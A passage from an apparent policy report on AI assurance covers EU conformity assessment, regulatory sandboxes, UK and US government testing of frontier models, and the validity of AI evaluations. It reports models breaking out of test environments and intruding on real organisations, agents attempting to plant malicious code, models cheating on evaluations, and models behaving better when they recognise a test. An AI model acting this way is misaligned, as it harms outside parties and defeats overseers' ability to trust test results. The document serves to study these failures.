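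The EU has made verification compulsory, but it lets the developers of most Annex III systems do the checking themselves. The main difference from a voluntary self-assessment is that authorities can later demand the documentation, investigate the system and order its withdrawal. They can also fine a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. This gives a developer a good reason to do the assessment honestly, but only if it thinks an authority might investigate.

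### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such requirements into something engineers can apply. The European Commission requests these standards from the European standards bodies and, when it accepts one, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows such a standard, authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. This is known as a presumption of conformity.

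Self-assessment depends heavily on these standards. If a standard specifies how to measure a hiring tool's error rate for different groups, an authority can repeat the measurement. If it only requires developers to choose suitable metrics, two developers could check very different things and both declare conformity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act's requirements concern the risks a system poses to people's health, safety and rights.

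The European standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay in the Digital Omnibus, the package that led to the July 2026 amendments. The main dates are now:

| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
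| A national regulatory sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026 the EU's procedure for high-risk systems is still mostly a plan, so nobody can yet measure how well it works. It will also miss many older systems at first, because the Act generally exempts those already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

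### The EU's sandboxes and testing facilities

When a trial in one of the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes ends, the supervising authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and the lessons from the trial. The developer can use this report in its conformity assessment, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it into account favourably.

A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act. It remains liable for any harm the trial causes, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk the developer cannot reduce. The protection gives companies a reason to tell a regulator about problems they might otherwise hide, but it may also make the authority reluctant to criticise a system it helped to shape.

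Spain opened a sandbox before the Act required one. It selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025. That December, the authorities drew partly on the pilot to publish 16 guides on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and conformity assessment. The guides can help other developers prepare, but they are not evidence that the 12 systems became safer.

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities provide places and equipment for testing, but not supervision by a regulator. In 2023, the Commission and member states launched four networks, for healthcare, farming, manufacturing, and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. A company with a weeding robot, for example, can try it in real fields with specialists who can measure its performance. Singapore's sandbox has no such facilities, which matters less for chatbots than for machines. A successful trial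 at an EU facility can supply evidence for a conformity assessment but does not replace one.

### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox for medical devices that use AI. In December 2024, the MHRA announced five technologies for the pilot. Each raises a question that is hard to answer with rules designed for products that change little after approval, which is why a regulator might want to run trials before it rewrites its rules.

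| Technology | What it is meant to do | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Lenus Stratify | Predict which patients with chronic lung disease will become seriously ill | How much explanation does a doctor need to use the prediction safely? |
| A radiology tool from Philips | Draft the concluding summary of a radiology report | How can a manufacturer find errors that read like correct findings? |
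| SmartGuideline | Answer clinicians' questions from national medical guidance | What should it do if the guidance contains no answer? |
| OncoFlow | Help clinicians plan the care of cancer patients | When does organising information become medical advice? |
| Federated AI Monitoring Service | Watch how other AI tools perform in hospitals | How large a drop in performance should lead to action? |

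Unlike the others, the last technology could become part of the checking system. An AI tool's performance can decline when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat different patients, even if nobody changes the software. A test before release cannot detect this, so somebody has to keep measuring performance after release. This is difficult because the hospital needs to know the correct diagnosis to tell whether the AI was wrong, and that may take months to emerge.

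The second phase also covered planned changes, which the makers of Octopath wanted to explore. A predetermined change control plan lists the permitted changes and the tests that each new version has to pass. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain a diagnostic tool on new images as long as the tool still detects at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of cases. Extending the tool to detect a new type of cancer would require a new assessment. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn after release changes in ways that the developer specified and documented for the first one.

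Such a plan only works if the test cases stay secret from the people retraining the tool and continue to resemble the hospital's patients.

The Airlock sandbox is meant to change the rules as well as the products. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare, and the sandbox gives the commission practical cases. Until the MHRA turns the lessons from those cases into requirements for every manufacturer, companies outside the sandbox have no duty to repeat the tests that participants tried.

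## What can government testing of the most capable models establish?

A hospital can test whether its AI summariser omits allergies, but it can't easily test whether the underlying language model could help someone break into a power company or make a biological weapon. Those tests require specialist and sometimes secret knowledge, and usually a version of the model without the filters in the customer version. The UK and US governments have therefore set up their own testers.

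The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

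### What access do the testers get?

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. The UK government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

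Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a model shows what it could do if somebody got around its filters. To find out how well the filters work, a tester has to attack the product with the filters on. CAISI's agreements waive the companies' terms of service so that its staff can do this, according to slides NIST (2026) presented in March.

CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also measures how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. AISI covers similar ground but also studies how models behave without a human attacker, for example whether they would sabotage safety research. Neither institute's tests for these dangers measure how often a hospital's summariser invents a diagnosis.

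CAISI's announcement sets no minimum period for a test. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears. A tester with a few days and a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do something it could do with more time and computing power.

CAISI shares results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards. Other parts of the US government can take part through a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. The public has no right to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. AISI publishes some findings on American models. For example, it reported that GPT-5.5 was the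 second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

### A published test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download and modify it. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

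One test, ExploitBench, gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far they got in building a working attack for each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June.

The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

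| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers disabled the safeguards on the American models to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

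The single complete attack may matter more than the large gap in average performance. The testers concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. But the 10% figure comes from only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

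The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the target. But the testers capped how much text the model could process, and an attacker with more money could exceed that cap.

Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, provided the tester confirms that the model solved the task as intended. Testers need to check this because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Even if the 41 flaws were typical of flaws in V8, zero full exploits would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7%, and other software or better instructions might give a different result.

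Each institute has also estimated how far open-weight models trail the leading models. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. AISI, which looked only at hacking, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Governments can use such estimates to judge roughly how long defenders have before an ability that only a few companies control becomes available to anyone.

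The models that CAISI has publicly reported on recently are mostly Chinese, while much of its work on unreleased American models remains confidential. CAISI is not neutral between the two countries, since its declared aims include supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. Its report on GLM-5.2 uses the developer's self-reported results alongside CAISI's own tests. For Kimi K3, readers have some protection against bias because a British institute took part and other researchers can run ExploitBench, which is public.

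### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which added a second route for testing before release. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

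The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order names rural hospitals among the operators that should get better access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

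The 30 days therefore end at the release to selected partners, which may come before the public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Even if the review found a serious danger, the order would give the government no power to stop the release. The administration has used other means, though. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

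In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the covered label itself isn't voluntary and that the NSA applies it through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order attaches no duty to the label, which weakens the objection, but customers or insurers might still treat a labelled model differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that secrecy lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

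The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold. CAISI might still catch that danger in its own tests if it had an agreement with the developer.

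### What can the public learn from a secret review?

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, and invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a private briefing. A company that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it had not seen.

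The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when 28 organisations wrote to Trump to ask for its release. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), has signatories from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The signatories argue that the public should be able to hold the government to account when it gets priority access to powerful technology, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also say that Congress needs to see the framework while it is writing its own AI laws.

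A government can reasonably keep parts of its testing secret. If it published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer measure general ability. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals repeat the attack. Developers may also refuse to take part if they expect the government to reveal their trade secrets.

These reasons mainly support withholding test tasks, detailed findings and company data. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who takes part, how long a review lasts, which agencies see the results or what happens after a bad result. The coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but wants it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details.

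A secret result can still help the people allowed to see it. If a review shows that a model can find flaws in hospital software, officials can warn the software's maker before criminals get a similar model. The model's developer can also strengthen its filters.

The public learns much less. Suppose a company announces that the government reviewed its model before release. The government may have found nothing, found a problem that the company fixed, or found one that the company ignored. If a company can release its model in all three cases, the announcement doesn't help a hospital tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

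The government could make secret testing more informative without publishing the tasks. It could report each year how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold, how many serious problems it found and how many of those problems remained at release. An outside expert with a security clearance could check those totals. Readers would still have to trust the government and the expert, but they would know what the review covered and whether it changed anything.

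### How secure is the British institute's access?

A second government's tests can check American results that the public can't see. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before release, a request that threatened this check. According to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted an American review first "because they're American companies".

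If a model can find unknown flaws in American software, every extra organisation that holds it early adds a chance of a leak, which is some reason to limit early access. But that risk justifies a short delay or tighter security better than it justifies keeping a close ally's testers out until release. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Trump also gave a political reason, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

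The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' summary, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

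AISI gets models under voluntary agreements, as Country News notes, so it cannot compel a developer to hand one over. Even a short interruption can matter, because a developer could release a model before AISI had tested it. A seventeen-day gap is more than half as long as the longest review that the American order provides for.

Because access is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model, so the models AISI tests may be safer than the ones it never sees. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders may not know whether it found no problem, kept a finding confidential or never got access. A public list of the models it requested, received and tested would show which ones it had access to without revealing any results.

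### When models under test reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, two developers and AISI disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during security tests. OpenAI was the first, reporting on 21 July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

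Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude models had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

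The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. A company that had not gone back through its records could honestly have reported no incidents.

AISI's case came from a comparison of two simulated networks, in which it ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

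Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside its task, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These are not reliable failure rates for either model, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. The rates also can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

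The barriers failed in different ways. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to be isolated, while Anthropic's used a connection that nobody knew was open. AISI's agents never escaped their test environment, because they were already allowed to access the internet. A tester therefore has to check that the barrier exists, that it can withstand the model, and that anything the model can still reach is safe to expose to it.

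Speed of detection also matters. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter network controls, and says that containment should not depend on a model respecting its limits. NIST has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

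The accident was the first time AISI had seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without specific prompting, and its planned measurements had not produced such evidence. In September, AISI reported that in a simulated test of similar behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models did. It is harder to establish whether a model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested.

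Some of the danger in these tests comes from the conditions that make them informative. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, but testers have to turn those safeguards off to measure what a model can do without them. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but the results may then understate what an attacker with a connection could achieve. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

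## Do good test results predict safe behaviour in use?

AISI's planned tests had not shown that a model would try to deceive real people, and AISI discovered this only by accident. A hospital can't wait for a chance discovery like this before it chooses a summariser, so it has to treat a test result as a forecast of how the tool will behave in use. The forecast is useful only if other competent testers would get much the same result, the test measures the right quality, and that quality carries over from the test to the ward.

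### Would another tester get the same result?

Government testers have compared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group, which used to call itself a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first pilot in 2024, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

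In a larger exercise in early 2025, nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they translated more than 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model. Results could change a lot with the language of the prompts. In Japan's tests, prompt injection succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese but only 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A hospital in Osaka could therefore learn little about how safely a model behaves in Japanese from good test results in English.

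The choice of grader also mattered. An LLM judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Japan's results for 400 answers from each model show that even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
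| Failure rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was acceptable 90% of the time for one model and 95% for the other. But most answers were harmless, so agreement was easy. The judge missed half of the first model's failures and nearly two-thirds of the second's. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so they might have disagreed with it more often if they had worked independently.

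Some of the judge's mistakes were basic. In one French test, the model was supposed to keep a password secret, but it replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the model had protected the secret, even though "Delta012" was the password.

People also disagreed with each other. French and English annotators judged similar answers about disabling copyright protection differently because they disagreed on how much detail made an answer usable. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about infringing its copyright made no sense there.

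In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a later exercise that tested two AI agents for fraud and data leaks, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The better of two LLM judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. For example, when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as partial compliance, while some LLM judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, on a follow-up exercise, also traces some inconsistent grading to different opinions about a task and its context.

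In the other half of the exercise, British, EU and Australian testers varied the settings for two models on 119 hacking tasks. Most changes made little difference, including rewording the instructions, removing a tool, and doubling the limit on how much text the model could process. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect.

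Individual results were less stable. On 45 of one benchmark's 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 39. A tester who ran each task once could easily report that a model lacked a skill it had. Some failures may also have come from faulty test environments. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

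These exercises show that language and grading can change a verdict. They are weaker evidence on whether independent laboratories would agree, because Singapore ran most of the language tests and sent the outputs to other members for annotation. A more direct check would be to give several laboratories the same application and instructions and compare the verdicts they reach before conferring, as medical laboratories already do with blood samples.

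### What do the tests measure?

Testers can agree on a result even when the test measures the wrong thing. In the agent exercise, hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were less competent in Farsi rather than safer. Both agents often failed to operate the translated tools, and an agent passed this kind of test if the attack failed for any reason. The team therefore expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

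A lack of skill could also lower an agent's safety score. An agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't operate the necessary tool, and such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The two agents' average pass rates of 46% and 23% therefore reflect both safety and skill. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of scenario.

Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started with 46,114 papers, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and had 29 experts select and review the final set.

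| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

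Nearly half of the definitions were of qualities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles harder ones.

The review covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that assurance firms run for clients. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an assurance firm that uses an existing benchmark cannot assume that the benchmark's creators checked what it measures.

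Comparing tests with each other is one way to check whether they measure what they are meant to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If two hallucination tests ranked ten summarisers in completely different orders, at least one would be a poor measure of hallucination. If both gave the best scores to the shortest summaries, they might be measuring length rather than hallucination.

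Guidance for outside testers now covers some of these problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells them to define precisely the quality they are measuring, justify each test's relevance to real use and check automated scores against human judgements. It warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. But the guidance is mainly about what models can do. It doesn't cover red-teaming, agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how to interpret results. A hospital would most need help in these areas to predict safety from a score.

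### Medical advice that didn't reach the user

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens in real use. It can be low even if the model can give the right answers, as a randomised experiment on medical advice shows.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person falls ill at home, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

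The models did well at naming conditions when they received the full scenario directly, but much of that information was lost when people asked the questions.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model mentions a condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

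Participants without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they correctly decided whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance, and only 43% of all those decisions were correct.

The transcripts suggest why. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

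A standard medical exam would not have revealed the problem. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not solve this. The simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related. This is a reason for caution about tests like the one Guardrails AI ran on Changi Airport's chatbot, where software played the customers. Such tests can find faults cheaply, but they may miss those that arise because real people explain themselves badly.

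Participants in the experiment imagined being ill, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. Newer models have also overtaken the three that the researchers tested, and might ask better questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often today's chatbots mislead patients, but it does show that testing a model's knowledge cannot replace testing the model with its users. For the summariser, this would mean checking what doctors decide after reading a summary, because they might overlook a correct allergy warning.

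### A sepsis alarm and a cancer screening trial

The American company Epic sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at the hospital was 0.63.

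Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold the researchers examined, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had sepsis. The health news outlet STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The independent study was more informative than Epic's figures because it took place where doctors used the model, but hundreds of hospitals had installed it before the study.

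Tests in use can also confirm a benefit. A Swedish randomised trial studied AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*). Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while the usual two radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although chance could explain that difference.

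The trial measured radiologists and software working together and followed the women long enough to find cancers that the screening had missed. A high score on old X-rays could not have shown how well the two worked together or which cancers they would miss in practice. But in a study cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, even though the AI alone did better than both groups. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence for that way of working in that screening programme, but other software or another division of labour would need its own test.

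### When a model recognises the test

Unlike the sepsis model, language models can often detect that they are being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its results will overstate how safely it behaves in use. Regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

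If a summariser passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, but only if the tests resemble real use. If the model recognises 270 of them as tests and is more careful on those, only the other 30 show how it ordinarily behaves, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. If it recognises all 300, the result sets no bound on failures in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model questions such as whether the user seemed to need the answer. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The highest score, from Claude Opus 4.6, means that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random transcript of real use about 89% of the time. The newest model did best within each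 of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, though with different transcripts.

These measurements have their own validity problems. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations involving Claude as more realistic than those involving GPT or Gemini models. A study's results could therefore depend on which company's model its real conversations came from. Results also depended on how the questions were worded, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

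Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. To find that out, researchers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the rate of such remarks on one set of Anthropic's test scenarios rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and that the scenarios closely resembled ones used in the training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% during the training of another model, in Apollo Research's work with OpenAI.

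Training on test-like scenarios may make later tests less reliable. When a developer trains a model not to repeat bad behaviour found in a test, the model may learn to recognise tests instead of learning to behave well everywhere. Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without writing that it has.

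### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that recognises a test might still behave normally, so researchers have tried changing a model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the same model faced the same scenarios with and without the change. But altering a model's internal activity may change more than its awareness.

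Other results are less alarming. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added remarks about testing to a model's reasoning or removed them. In one study, this changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, by Knecht and colleagues (2026), it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and direction of the effects differed between models.

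Some of these disagreements may come from differences in what the researchers changed. Removing the sentence "this looks like a test" from a model's output may not remove whatever led the model to write it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to act on that recognition can vary independently. A high detection score is therefore a reason to doubt a clean result, but it doesn't show that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

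Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the international agent exercise, one agent agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, but it described the task as an exercise and warned against doing the same in real life. It might have refused if it had believed the application was genuine. Mistaking a real situation for a test is more dangerous. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude mostly assumed that real organisations' systems were part of the exercise.

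Testers can find it hard to know when a result is too weak to report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Declining was more useful to readers than a clean score without a warning. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a detection score beside each safety result, so that readers can judge how far to discount the result.

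### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Another solution is to make the test almost identical to real use. In 2025 OpenAI began to develop production evaluations, which reuse real conversations with an existing model. Testers remove the existing model's last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and check it for misbehaviour. Because a real user wrote the messages, the conversation contains far fewer signs that it is a test.

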